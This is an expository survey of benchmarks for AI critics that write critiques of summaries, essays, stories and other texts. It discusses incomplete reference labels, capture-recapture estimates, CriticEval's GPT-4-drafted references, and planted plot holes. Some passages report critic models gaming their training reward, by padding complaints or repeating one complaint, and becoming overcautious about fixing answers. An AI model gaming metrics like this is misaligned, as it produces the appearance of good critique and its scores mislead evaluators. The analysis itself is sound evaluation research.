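When a critic has to list flaws instead of giving a verdict, the most damaging label error is often a real flaw missing from the reference list. Suppose a critic makes 10 complaints about a summary, and 4 of them match 4 of the 6 reference flaws. Its precision is 40 percent (4/10) and its recall is 67 percent (4/6). An expert then finds that 4 of the 6 unmatched complaints are valid and adds them to the list. The critic now matches 8 of 10 flaws with 10 complaints, so its precision and recall are both 80 percent.

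The same correction can lower a more cautious critic's score. If that critic makes 5 complaints and matches the same 4 of the original 6 flaws, its F1 is 73 percent at first, compared with 50 percent for the other critic. When the list grows to 10 flaws, the cautious critic's recall falls to 40 percent and its F1 to 53 percent, while the other critic's F1 rises to 80 percent.

However, the correction also introduces a bias. The four new flaws are on the list because one critic found them, while flaws that both critics missed are still absent. For a fair comparison, the expert should review every critic's unmatched complaints, which is a reason to keep a benchmark's labels open to revision. Even then, measured recall will be too high if all the critics miss the same flaws.

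Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) showed how large the problem can be in *STORYSUMM*. They had language models write 96 summaries of 32 amateur short stories from Reddit, then hired three annotators to check every sentence. The annotators found 35 unfaithful summaries, and their agreement was high enough (a kappa of 0.85) that most researchers would have accepted the labels as the truth.

Three of the researchers then read the summaries and settled their differences by discussion. They found 43 unfaithful summaries, including 19 that the annotators had passed. But they had missed 11 that the annotators had caught, and before the discussion all three had agreed on only 46 percent of the summaries. Next, a new group of annotators reviewed possible errors that GPT-4 had suggested. This turned up further real errors along with many false ones, which the researchers removed. In one real error,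 a summary said a man had turned a woman down and called her a Karen. In the story, the man's husband calls her that.

The merged labels had 60 unfaithful summaries instead of 35. Under the original labels, the best automatic critic, which used GPT-4 to check a summary claim by claim, scored 67 percent and the researchers' judgments scored 69, so the critic seemed about as good as an expert. Under the merged labels, the critic scored 65 and the researchers 86. That comparison favors the researchers, because the merged labels include every summary they had called unfaithful, so none of those calls could count as a false alarm. This bias doesn't affect how often the critic was right when it called a summary faithful, which fell from 78 percent under the original labels to 51 percent under the merged ones.

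### Estimating how many flaws everyone missed

Software engineers have the same difficulty when several people inspect a program and want to know how many faults are left. They borrowed capture-recapture from ecology, where researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's first use in software inspection to 1992.

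Suppose one annotator finds 12 flaws in a report, another finds 10, and 4 of these are the same. The second annotator has found 4 of the first one's 12 flaws, which suggests a recall of one third. If the 10 flaws are a third of the total, the total is 30. In symbols, with n₁ and n₂ flaws found by each annotator and m found by both,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{4} = 30$$

Together the annotators found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain. A critic that matched all 18 would have a measured recall of 100 percent, but its true recall would be closer to 60 percent.

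The estimate assumes that knowing whether one annotator found a flaw doesn't help predict whether the other will. This assumption fails when some flaws are much easier to see than others. For example, 6 of 30 flaws might be so obvious that everyone finds them, while each annotator has a one-in-six chance of finding each of the other 24. Each annotator would then find about 10 flaws, and they would have about 6.7 in common. The formula would give 10 × 10 / 6.7, or about 15, which is half the real number.

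Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, say that real software inspections don't fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture and that the method therefore underestimates the remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Most benchmarks have two or three annotators per text.

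The estimate can also be too high. If one annotator checks facts while the other looks for omissions, they will find few of the same flaws. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same flaw. A stricter reader who accepts only 3 of the 4 matches gets an estimate of 40 instead of 30.

The story summaries allow a rough check of the method if we count unfaithful summaries instead of single flaws. The hired annotators found 35, the researchers found 43, and 24 were in both sets. The formula gives an estimated total of 35 × 43 / 24, or about 63. The two groups had found 54 between them, and the third method brought the total to 60. The estimate is encouragingly close to that, although a fourth method might well have found more.

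The researchers had reason to believe those errors were real. The method depends on this, because two groups rarely make the same false complaint, and fewer matches raise the estimate. On the longer hotel descriptions, the groups made 176 and 154 marks. A lenient F1 of 0.34 corresponds to roughly 56 matches, which would imply about 480 errors in total. That estimate is meaningless because more than half of the marks that experts reviewed weren't errors.

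### Small edits to sound summaries

Laban and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by giving annotators an easier question. Their benchmark, SummEdits, has 6,348 summaries in ten domains, including news, podcasts, US legislation and Shakespeare's plays. They built it in three steps:

1. An annotator reads a document and a summary of it, and rejects the summary if it contains a factual error or is badly written. About 58 percent passed.
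2. A language model, GPT-3.5, makes many small changes to the summary.
3. The same annotator labels each edited version consistent with the document, inconsistent with it, or borderline.

The original summary of a scene from *Coriolanus* said that an alliance with the Volscians would endanger Rome. Changing "alliance" to "collaboration" kept the summary consistent with the scene. Another version said that an alliance with the Romans would endanger the Volscians, which is plainly wrong. The annotator already knew the scene and the original summary, and only had to decide whether each change made the summary inconsistent.

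The average kappa was 0.82 with all three labels and 0.92 after the team removed every item that any annotator had called borderline. Some of that increase is automatic, because people were likely to differ on the removed items. The method cost about $300 for a new domain, while the team estimated that ordinary annotation would have cost $6,000.

A critic taking the test doesn't see the original summary, so its task is harder than the annotator's. GPT-4, the best model in 2023, scored 82 percent, and people scored an estimated 91 percent. When the team also gave GPT-4 the original summary, it scored 89 percent.

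The same approach still gives high agreement. *LongNovel* (2026) paired sound summaries of Chinese novels with faulty versions of them, and two annotators reached a kappa between 0.82 and 1.00 for every type of error.

This method makes the labels clearer, but it can't produce some kinds of flaws. Of the inconsistent summaries in SummEdits, 78 percent had a changed name or phrase and 48 percent had a word replaced by its opposite (a summary could have several changes). By contrast, in one of Subbiah and colleagues' stories, the narrator speaks to a dead mother who had been cruel, and all three models made an error of interpretation by writing that the narrator found the conversation pleasant or comforting. No single word shows the error, so a reader has to understand the relationship to see it. SummEdits also leaves out borderline cases, including any like the green jacket, although critics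 will encounter many of them in use.

The flaws are also planted, almost all of them by one model. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that testing a critic on artificial mistakes can't establish how well it detects realistic ones, and they collected errors that models had made without being asked to. To get clear labels, they chose tasks such as writing a mathematics problem that meets a list of requirements. They rejected ordinary summarization because people can't judge objectively whether a summary includes the important content.

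SummEdits doesn't test for omissions. It tests whether the document supports what the summary says, so a summary that omits the most important fact still counts as consistent. The missing video game in OpenAI's Minecraft example wouldn't count as an error. Marking spans doesn't capture omissions either, since there are no words to mark, and Kasner and colleagues recommend combining it with another method. The 2026 translation study included a category for missing content, but even the human annotators agreed poorly on it.

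## CriticEval and the scoring of written critiques

Lan and colleagues built CriticEval in 2024 to grade written critiques with a judge model. It contains 3,608 reference critiques, while the earlier tests of written critiques that they list had between 232 and 450.

### Nine tasks and four abilities

Five of CriticEval's nine tasks have no checker: summarizing, translating English into Chinese, answering everyday questions, chatting, and responding harmlessly to users who ask for something harmful. The other four are two styles of mathematical solution, and programming with and without the results of running the code. The benchmark tests four abilities:

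- Feedback: the critic says what is wrong with a response, suggests improvements and gives it a score.
- Comparison: the critic says which of two responses is better and why.
- Correction: the model rewrites a response to fix its flaws.
- Judging feedback (or "meta-feedback"): the model scores a critique that another model wrote.

The scores and preferences are easy to grade because Lan and colleagues could compare them with human labels. For preferences, they showed the critic each pair of responses in both orders and gave credit only if it chose correctly both times, since models often favor a response because of its position.

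CriticEval collected responses from models of very different strength. Annotators rated these from 1 to 7 with GPT-4's help, and the team picked a poor, a middling and a good response to each request. For most tasks, the team added a fourth response that was meant to be free of flaws. On the open-ended tasks, GPT-4 produced this response by revising its own work over several rounds.

### GPT-4's drafts and the human revisions

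GPT-4 also drafted the reference critiques, which people then checked and revised. This was partly to save money. Lan and colleagues estimated that writing all the critiques from scratch would cost almost $29,000, whereas adding a task with GPT-4's drafts cost about $300. It was also to improve quality, because annotators who wrote critiques from scratch in a trial overlooked obvious or severe problems, much as OpenAI's labelers had with the misleading summaries.

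Annotators revised 25 percent of GPT-4's drafts for feedback, 35 percent for comparisons and 48 percent for corrections, so most of the reference feedback is GPT-4's own. GPT-4 had access to the correct answer when drafting critiques for mathematics and code, but not for the open-ended tasks. For the chat and question-answering tasks, Lan and colleagues urged annotators to look up facts online.

One published example suggests that the annotators could miss serious errors. A user asked how to detail a car, which means cleaning it thoroughly. The response told the user to remove the fuel tank, take out the seat belts and dashboard, and dismantle the engine. The response's human-checked rating was 5 out of 7. A critique by GPT-3.5 praised it as a comprehensive guide but recommended mentioning microfiber towels. Three people rated this critique, giving it 6, 5 and 4 points.

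### Grading against a reference worth 8 points

The judge model, also GPT-4, reads the request, the response, the reference critique and the critique being graded. The prompt sets the reference's score at 8 out of 10 and allows a higher score for a better critique. The judge writes a comparison and then gives a score from 1 to 10.

In one case, a user asked for music from the 1920s, and the response suggested "King of the Jazz Band" and "In the Mood". The reference critique points out that Glenn Miller recorded "In the Mood" in 1939 and that the other title isn't a recognizable song. The open model Qwen-72B accepted both titles and recommended adding background about them. The judge gave Qwen-72B's critique 2 points, which seems right.

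In another case, a user wanted a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish, and got a repetitive list of chopped vegetables. The critique under test was one sentence: "The recipe for Koldskål is not provided." The judge gave it 8 points without a reference and 2 points with the reference, which lists four problems and suggests improvements. The short critique states the one flaw that matters, and two of the reference's four problems (the recipe is for the wrong dish, and the response doesn't answer the request) are nearly the same complaint. It is therefore debatable whether the lower score is a success for the reference, as Lan and colleagues present it. Here the reference determined how long and detailed a critique had to be, as well as which flaws it had to find.

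The evidence that references help is nevertheless fairly good. Three people scored a set of critiques, and Lan and colleagues used Spearman correlation to measure how well models' scores agreed with theirs. The correlation is 1 if two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.47 without references and 0.66 with them, while people's average correlation with each other was 0.79. Two of the three other models improved by a similar amount, and the third, GPT-3.5, barely changed. On comparisons and corrections, GPT-4 with references reached 0.70 and 0.82, close to the human averages of 0.77 and 0.87.

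However, these figures cover all nine tasks, and judging critiques seems to be much harder on the open-ended ones. Averaged over all the models in the study, the correlation with human judgments was 0.23 on mathematics and code but only 0.03 on the other five tasks. For summaries it was 0.01. Many of those models were weak, so the averages don't show that GPT-4 did as badly, but its correlation on open-ended tasks could be much lower than its overall 0.66.

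Lan and colleagues also tested whether higher-scoring critiques are more useful. They had Llama-2-70B revise responses to the open-ended tasks using different critiques. The revisions averaged 5.5 points with its own critiques, 6.3 with critiques from InternLM2-20B, which had scored higher, and 7.1 with the reference critiques. This result is partly circular, because the judge compared each revision with a reference correction that GPT-4 had drafted after drafting the reference critique. A model that follows the reference critique will tend to produce something like the reference correction, whether or not the critique is good.

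### Results by task and by response quality

Models' written feedback scored an average of 4.9 on the open-ended tasks and 3.2 on mathematics and code. Lan and colleagues conclude that mathematics and code are harder to critique. That may be true, but the reference critiques used for comparison also differed. Their drafter had seen the answer when critiquing mathematical solutions but had no such advantage with summaries. A weaker reference makes it easier to score close to 8 points.

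Feedback on better responses scored slightly lower, averaging 5.1 for poor responses, 4.8 for middling ones and 4.7 for good ones. This is probably because the errors in better responses are harder to spot. Annotators classed 75 percent of the errors in poor responses as obvious and 48 percent of those in good responses as subtle.

GPT-4 lost its usual lead over other critics on the supposedly flawless responses. Its feedback scored 8.4 on poor responses but 6.1 on flawless ones, while GPT-3.5's went from 5.8 to 6.0. Several other models that were weaker overall scored slightly higher than GPT-4. One likely reason is that a critic that overlooks flaws is not penalized when there are none, while a critic that is good at finding flaws may invent some. A benchmark made up only of flawed responses would not show this drop.

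### Whether the references favor GPT-4

GPT-4 drafted the reference critiques, judged the critiques being tested, and ranked first among the critics, with 7.8 points for feedback. One objection is that it was graded on its resemblance to itself. Lan and colleagues partly concede this, writing that GPT-4's drafts inevitably influenced the annotators on more open-ended tasks, such as chat and question answering, so the revised critiques may still be "sub-optimal".

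The comparison with people makes the objection look serious. Lan and colleagues had annotators do the critic's job on the test set:

| | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Written feedback (1–10) | 7.84 | 5.61 |
| Written comparisons (1–10) | 7.89 | 5.22 |
| Corrections on open-ended tasks (1–10) | 7.69 | 6.63 |
| Correlation of feedback scores with human labels | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Right preferences in comparisons | 57% | 61% |
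| Right corrections in mathematics and code | 70% | 76% |

People did better on all three measures that didn't involve a reference critique or a judge model, and worse on all three that did.

Lan and colleagues' explanation is that people wrote short, general critiques that left out problems and suggestions, although they made fewer mistakes. Complaints about something that was correct made up 11 percent of the faults in the human feedback, compared with 16 percent for GPT-4. The annotators also weren't the best critics available. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't answer the objection. The judge rated people's critiques as incomplete because it compared them with long critiques that GPT-4 had drafted. The koldskål case shows how severely this could penalize someone who states only the main flaw.

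Other results are evidence against a simple bias toward GPT-4. On the five open-ended tasks, the Chinese model GLM-4 scored 8.15 for feedback and 8.1 for corrections, compared with GPT-4's 8.09 and 7.7. GPT-4 also did poorly on the flawless responses, even though the references for them began as its own drafts. The judge showed no sign of giving longer critiques higher scores.

Auto-J and UltraCM, two models trained on GPT-4's critiques, offer a more direct test. If sounding like GPT-4 were enough, they should score much higher than Llama-2-13B-Chat, an ordinary chat model from the same family. Averaged over the open-ended tasks, they scored 5.0 and 4.9, and Llama scored 5.0. They were 1.2 to 2.0 points ahead of Llama on chat and summaries, but behind it on translation and harmlessness. They may have learned to find more flaws in chats and summaries, or only to write about them as GPT-4 does,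 but the scores don't show which.

The judge's agreement with people doesn't rule out favoritism toward GPT-4 either. The critiques in the tests of comparisons and corrections came from five models, none of them GPT-4, so those tests couldn't reveal such favoritism. The human raters also followed the same protocol as the judge, so they may have shared any bias that the references introduced. A better test would have experts write references without seeing a draft, then check whether the ranking changes. CriticEval's ranking of weaker models against each other is reasonably credible, but its finding that GPT-4 writes better critiques than people isn't credible until someone runs such a test.

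### Splitting a critique into points

A single score out of 10 doesn't show which complaints the judge accepted. MetaCritique, which appeared at about the same time as CriticEval, splits a critique into its smallest separate claims, called atomic information units, and checks each one. Lan and colleagues accepted that this was reliable for feedback but questioned whether it would work for other abilities and tasks.

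A benchmark that checks a critique's claims one at a time also needs a list of reference points to measure recall, because a critique can make true claims and still miss an error. In its critique of the 1920s music, Qwen-72B correctly said that Glenn Miller's orchestra had a hit with "In the Mood", but missed that the song was from the wrong decade.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, took that list from critiques written by people. They were training models to compare two responses, write a critique and choose the better response. Their human critiques came from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people had explained their preferences. The scoring works as follows:

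1. A judge model extracts the core points from the human critique and from the model's critique, leaving out minor quibbles.
2. It matches the two lists, which gives the model's precision and recall against the human points.
3. If F1 is above 0.5, the critique counts as sound.

Suppose the human critique makes two core points and the model makes three, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the model's critique fails. If the model had made only the matching point, F1 would be 0.67 and its critique would pass. A model that makes both human points and four others has an F1 of exactly 0.5 and fails, even if the other four are correct. The rule favors short critiques and, like any scoring against an incomplete reference list, penalizes correct points that the list omits.

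Wang and colleagues checked the method on 49 critiques that they had labeled correct or incorrect by hand. When they asked GPT-5 mini whether each critique was correct, it agreed with their label in 24 cases, no better than guessing. When it instead compared core points with the human critique, it agreed in 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement rose from 36 to 45. With so few critiques, GPT-5 mini's true rate of agreement when comparing core points could be from about 73 to 93 percent, but the improvement is too large to be chance. The improvement also supports CriticEval's finding that a judge does much better with a reference, in this case one written by a person.

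By this measure, models often choose correctly for poor reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response, its critique failed 26 percent of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failed 34 percent of the time. In one example, a model prefers the better of two answers about the French Revolution because of its structure and says that both are factually correct, while the human critique says that the worse answer contains historical errors. Some of the failed critiques may be sound but make different points from the human's, so the true rates could be lower. In mathematics, the team found that right answers very rarely came with faulty reasoning. They attribute the difference to guessing, since it is easier to guess between two options than to guess a number.

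The team then used the score in training. When a model chose the right response, it received a reward, plus a bonus if its critique also passed. Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training examples had human critiques, so the team trained a second model to predict the bonus for the rest. The 7-billion-parameter version trained with the bonus chose correctly more often on all seven benchmarks than a version trained without it, averaging 63.4 percent against 61.6. The paper gives the first average as 64.8, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4.

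Its critiques also had a more varied vocabulary, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs compared with 1,633 for a model trained only on its choices. Words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised responses using only the critiques, it won slightly more often (7.0 percent against 6.6) on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests.

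Training also revealed ways to game the measure. When Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, the model produced a huge number of complaints, and its reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. Rewarding F1 instead prevented this, but in long training runs the model learned to repeat the same complaint, so the team had to instruct the judge to check for repetition first. A critic trained to do well on a benchmark with the same scoring could exploit it in the same ways. The researchers also warn that human critiques from one population may not suit people with other preferences.

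### Scoring the revision instead

If a critique is meant to improve the work, a benchmark can have a model revise the work and score the revision instead of the critique's text. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with eight sets of questions, five in mathematics and three multiple-choice. The critic reads a solution, writes a critique and then a corrected solution, and its score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer.

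CriticEval abandoned verdicts because of a human review of critiques from a second benchmark called CriticBench, which appeared in 2024. In the review, 32 percent of critiques with a correct verdict were of low quality, while 78 percent of those with an incorrect verdict were of high quality (both figures are calculated from the paper's table). A correct verdict was therefore not a sign of a good critique in this sample.

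A correct answer after revision doesn't prove that the critique was good, because the model might have ignored the original solution and solved the problem again. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and added a check to catch this, but a model that is better at mathematics will still produce better corrections from the same critique. That may partly explain why o1-mini, the only model in their main comparison built for extended reasoning, was the only one that improved its own solutions by critiquing them.

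In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used one model, the actor, to write and revise answers, and trained a second to write critiques that improve the revisions. When they rewarded the critic only for correct revisions in mathematics, it became too cautious. It protected right answers by encouraging the actor to leave its work alone, but did little to fix wrong ones. Extra reward for repairing wrong answers made the critic less cautious, but also led the actor to abandon more right ones. They therefore trained the critic first to recognize whether an answer was right, and only then to help with the revision. With this critic, a 7-billion-parameter actor improved from 46 to 58 percent on a set of competition problems.

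All of this depends on a checker for the final answer. For summaries of news articles, Xi and colleagues replaced the checker with a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how much people will like a response. It scored each summary before and after revision. The critic earned a reward for predicting the first score and for raising the second:

$$r = r_{\text{refine}} + \beta \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|f - s|}{\delta}\right)$$

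Here r_refine is the reward model's score for the revised summary, s is its score for the original, f is the critic's prediction of s, δ is the largest prediction error that still earns any reward, and β sets the weight of the prediction.

On 1,000 test articles, the average summary scored 19.7 on the reward model's own scale without a critic, 19.9 with an untrained critic and 20.8 with the trained one. On a scale of 1 to 10, the critic's average error in predicting the first score fell from 2.8 points to 1.0. Xi and colleagues regard this as evidence that their method works on open-ended tasks. But the same reward model provided the training signal and the test scores, so the result mainly shows that the critic learned what that model rewards. Training would not teach the critic to flag misleading sentences that the reward model fails to penalize, and it would encourage the critic to recommend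 any style that the reward model scores higher. Human ratings of the revised summaries would be needed to tell whether they had improved.

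## Expert comments on essays and planted plot holes in stories

Benchmarks for essays and stories mostly either collect experienced readers' comments on a text or deliberately add flaws to a sound one, as OpenAI's labelers did with summaries. CriticEval's reference critiques, by contrast, began as GPT-4 drafts. Readers can comment on anything from a comma to the whole argument, but they don't write down everything they notice. A planted contradiction has a known location, but a story can have many other kinds of flaws.

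### Nine scores for a literature review

Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, released 141 literature reviews by 51 graduate students writing in English as a second language. The students wrote them in 2021, during an online course on academic writing, about topics such as legalized cannabis and pacifism. Six people with experience in teaching English assessed the reviews, usually three people to a review. They gave a score from 1 to 10 on each of nine criteria, and could add a comment:

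- sources: the choice of material, and how well the review integrates and cites it;
- structure and content: the quality of the introduction, body and conclusion, the logic of the structure, and the clarity of the ideas;
- flow: the coherence of the ideas, and the use of connectors such as "however";
- language: grammar and sentence structure, and academic vocabulary.

Most of the analysis concerns three assessors, called B, C and F, who had each marked more than half of the reviews. Depending on the pair, their scores were within one point of each other 65 to 79 percent of the time. That sounds good, but most scores were close to 7 or 8, so two assessors would often be that close by luck. Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for this:

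$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the average squared difference between two assessors' scores for the same review, and D_e is what that average would be if one assessor's scores were shuffled among the reviews. The three pairs of assessors had values of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.41, on the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

Individual assessors weren't always consistent either. B accidentally marked one review twice, four days apart, and four of the nine scores differed by a point. F wrote "Decent number of citations" about three reviews and scored them 6, 7 and 8.

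The researchers had three language models do the same job and concluded that their assessments were "reasonably good", partly because the scores were usually within a point of a person's. When Llama-3 judged each criterion separately, it was within a point of F 88 percent of the time, which is more often than any two of the people were within a point of each other. But its weighted kappa with F was only 0.18. Its scores hardly varied. For clarity of ideas they averaged 6.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so it must have given nearly every review a 6 or a 7. Such scores are rarely far from an assessor's, but students can learn almost nothing from them about which reviews are unclear. The highest kappa between any model and any person was 0.24, just below the lowest between two people.

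### Counting the problems in a comment

The assessors' comments differed even more than their scores. B commented on the grammar of 92 percent of the reviews but on the logical structure of only one, while C commented on almost everything. B's silence about structure could mean that the structure was sound or that B chose not to comment on it. A benchmark that used B's comments as reference flaws would therefore penalize a critic for correctly pointing out poor organization that B hadn't mentioned.

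The team's grading method avoids this problem by not comparing a model's comments with the experts' comments at all. Instead, a language model takes each comment apart:

1. It extracts every problem that the comment states or implies.
2. For each problem, it records whether the comment points to a specific part of the review, offers a suggestion, and gives a correction that the student could apply without further thought.
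3. If there is such a correction, a second model reads the review and decides whether the problem is really there, whether it concerns the criterion in question, and whether the correction is right.

One comment on citations said that "Wilkinson ST, et al., 2015" should be "Wilkinson et al., 2015", that the reference list was inconsistent, and that the findings needed more precise language. The method extracts these as three problems. Each comes with a suggestion, but only the complaint about Wilkinson includes a correction, so only that one reaches step 3. The method counts the complaint about imprecise language as a problem whether or not the language was imprecise.

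A student can fix a citation by pasting in a corrected one, but can rarely fix a muddled argument that way. The method therefore does the least checking on the criteria that need the most judgment. Wang, Makarova and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation of feedback is indirect and that a large manual evaluation is still needed.

Step 3 also seems unfair to the human assessors. GPT-4 Turbo, which did the checking, accepted at least 96 percent of each model's corrections, compared with 85 to 95 percent of each person's. The researchers then looked at ten problems that people had raised and GPT-4 Turbo had said were absent from the review, and found that six were present. Of ten human corrections that GPT-4 Turbo had called wrong, five were accurate and three were matters of opinion.

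When the models judged each criterion in a separate prompt, they reported an average of 6.1 to 8.2 problems per comment, while the three assessors averaged 1.3 to 3.8. The models also found a problem every time, whereas only 56 percent of C's comments and 63 percent of F's mentioned one. The paper calls this an advantage of models, which don't get tired. It could equally be a sign of false alarms, since a critic that always finds fault can't tell a student which parts are good. The count also depends on the prompt, since the same models reported only about two problems per comment when they judged all nine criteria at once.

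The number of problems a comment raises is a poor guide to how helpful it is. The team had another model, o1-mini, rate the helpfulness of comments on two of the criteria. Within each style of prompt, the ratings of the models' comments had a correlation of −0.03 to 0.23 with the number of problems, and 0.30 to 0.50 with the number of problems tied to a specific part of the review.

All 30 students who answered an anonymous survey called the human feedback at least useful, and 24 of them called it very useful. The survey was in 2021, so they couldn't compare the feedback with the models' comments.

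*FeedEval* (2026) describes judge models that rate essay feedback for validity, specificity and helpfulness. Their ratings agreed closely with experts', and small language models revised essays more effectively when given feedback the judges had rated highly. This covers part of what Wang, Makarova and colleagues did not check, but measuring recall still requires a list of reference flaws.

### Merging three readers' remarks into a checklist

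Another team, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, built such lists for *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. Their creative-writing test uses pairs of texts written for the same request, including fiction, film reviews, essays and popular science. Three annotators independently choose the better text in each pair and give at least two strengths and two weaknesses of each text, with evidence where possible. Gemini 3 Flash then merges their remarks into a checklist by combining similar points, removing vague ones and resolving conflicts.

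One request was for an article about an experiment in which a laser stimulated single cells in the retina and people saw a new color. One of the two articles turned Oz, the name of the device, into "Professor Oz", cited the wrong journal and invented a research institute. The merged checklist has three points, and the first contains all of these errors. (The written instructions told annotators to judge writing quality and not factuality, but they evidently found this hard to ignore.)

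The critic then compares the two texts and lists its reasons. A judge model looks for the best match for each point on the checklist and gives it 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on how fully the critic has made the point. If s_ij is the score for matching point i with reason j, the critic's score for one pair of texts is

$$\frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij}$$

where n is the number of points on the checklist and π is a way of pairing them with the critic's reasons so that each point and each reason appears at most once. This stops a critic from earning credit for several points with one broad remark.

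The judge is also supposed to be strict about vague complaints. In one piece of fan fiction, a dragon shared the name of an existing character, Hinata, which was listed as confusing in the human checklist. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote only that the text "has a Hinata dragon". The judge gave it 0.25 for that point and nothing for the other two checklist points, for a total of 8 percent.

One-to-one matching works badly when a checklist point bundles several errors, as in the article about Professor Oz. A critic might list the professor, the journal and the institute as three separate reasons. Only one of these reasons can match the bundled point, and it covers only a third of the errors. If the judge gives it 0.5, the critic scores 0.5/3, or 17 percent. A critic that puts the same three errors into one sentence scores 1/3, or 33 percent. The separate reasons also use up three of the five reasons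 the test allows.

More importantly, merging hides disagreement. One annotator might find the end of a story moving while another finds it sentimental. If the merging model drops both remarks, a critic gets no credit for either view. If it keeps one, a critic who holds the other view loses credit for a reasonable opinion. The published example of a film review shows a third possibility. The annotators praise the review's in-depth analysis in their notes, but the merged checklist contains both praise for how effectively it handles the film's themes and the criticism that part of its analysis lacks depth.

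The merging model can also drop a remark that nobody disputed. In a companion test of general questions, a user claimed that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. One annotator pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas. GPT-5, which made the checklists for that test, left this correction out as extraneous. When GPT-5 was later tested as a critic, it also brought up Douglas Hurd, but the point matched nothing on the checklist.

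The published checklists don't record how many annotators made each point, and this omission can change how critics compare. If a checklist has one point that all three annotators made and three points that only one annotator made, a critic that finds only the unanimous point scores 25 percent, while a critic that finds only the other three scores 75 percent. Weighting each point by the number of annotators who made it would give both critics 3 out of 6, or 50 percent.

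Keeping the three annotators' lists separate and scoring a critic against each would be more informative. Each annotator could then also be scored against the other two. Without that human baseline, it is hard to know whether the best models' score of about 0.4 on the general questions is poor or close to what a careful person would get.

Wang and colleagues did show that the scores are stable. Replacing the judge with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, changed them very little. Models also ranked similarly on creative writing and the general questions (Spearman correlation 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place on creative writing. But both judges used the same checklists, so comparing their scores can't show what the merging left out.

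### Why preferences between stories aren't enough

LitBench and similar collections record which of two stories readers preferred. Researchers can use them to test whether a model predicts readers' taste, but a preference doesn't identify the flaws in either story. Readers may prefer a gripping story with a plot hole to a consistent but dull one, and a preference between two stories with weak endings doesn't show that both endings are weak.

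A model can also get better at predicting preferences while getting worse at explaining them. Wang and colleagues trained one version of a Qwen model only to choose the response that people preferred. They trained another to give the annotators' reasons as well, with no reward for good reasons if its choice was wrong. Both versions learned to choose about equally well during training. On the creative-writing checklists, the untrained model scored 0.239, the version trained only on choices scored 0.168, and the version also trained on reasons scored 0.253.

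The version trained only on choices learned to pick a winner and then praise it. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 percent to 62 percent. Training on reasons almost eliminated this pattern.

The gain on creative writing was only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 12 points on the general questions, which came from the same dataset as the training material. Learning why people prefer certain answers to coding or science questions apparently doesn't teach a model much about why they prefer certain stories. Even so, when the team used each version to train another model, the version trained on reasons produced a model that scored 69 percent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, against 62 percent for the other.

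### Planting a plot hole

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, chose a type of flaw that depends less on taste. A continuity error is a statement in a story that the rest of the story implies is false. If F is the set of statements that are true in the story and φ is one of them, then φ is a continuity error when

$$F \setminus \{\phi\} \Rightarrow \neg\phi$$

that is, when the other statements together imply that φ is false. The researchers also let readers draw on what they know about the world. In *Citizen Kane*, for example, Kane dies alone, yet reporters try to find out what his last word meant. The film never says that nobody hears the words of a man who dies alone, but viewers know it.

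The method starts with a published short story, usually a fairy tale, myth or legend, and uses GPT-4o for every automatic step except the rewriting, which GPT-4 Turbo does:

1. Divide the story into three acts.
2. List the facts that the first act establishes, and keep those of moderate importance to the plot. Reversing a trivial fact would change nothing later on, and reversing a central one would make the story nonsensical.
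3. Rewrite the whole story as if one of those facts were false.
4. Join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. Show a model which lines have changed and ask whether they contradict the rest. Keep the story if it says yes in at least four of five attempts.
6. Have at least three people decide whether the contradiction is real, and keep the story if a majority agree.

In one story, a traveler called Michael Hart stops at a house where some girls give him a meal. The girls then go out, and Hart says he "did not see them again". Two men carry in a corpse and make him roast it on a spit. In the altered version, the girls stay close to him when the men come in and follow him outside when the men throw him out. The contradiction is easy to see once someone points it out, but to find it, a reader has to remember half a sentence from before the corpse arrived.

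Annotators checked 300 or 350 altered stories (the paper gives both figures) and approved 207. The team had screened them partly with examples that ChatGPT got wrong, to exclude anyone who was using it to do the task. Annotators saw each proposed contradiction along with a model's explanation of it. This made their task much easier than searching a whole story, but it may also have led them to accept doubtful cases.

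One of the approved stories describes Sir Launcelot as gentle and always glad of other knights' success. Later it attributes the rivalries at court partly to "Sir Launcelot's aloof demeanor and his singular pursuit of personal glory". But many years have passed by then, so a reader could take this as a change in his character rather than an error.

### How students and models did

The benchmark combines the 207 altered stories with the same number of unaltered ones. A critic must report whether each story contains a continuity error and, if so, identify the sentences with the error and the sentences they contradict. It gets credit for an altered story if it finds at least one correct sentence of each kind, and for an unaltered story if it reports no error. A critic that never reports an error therefore scores 0.50.

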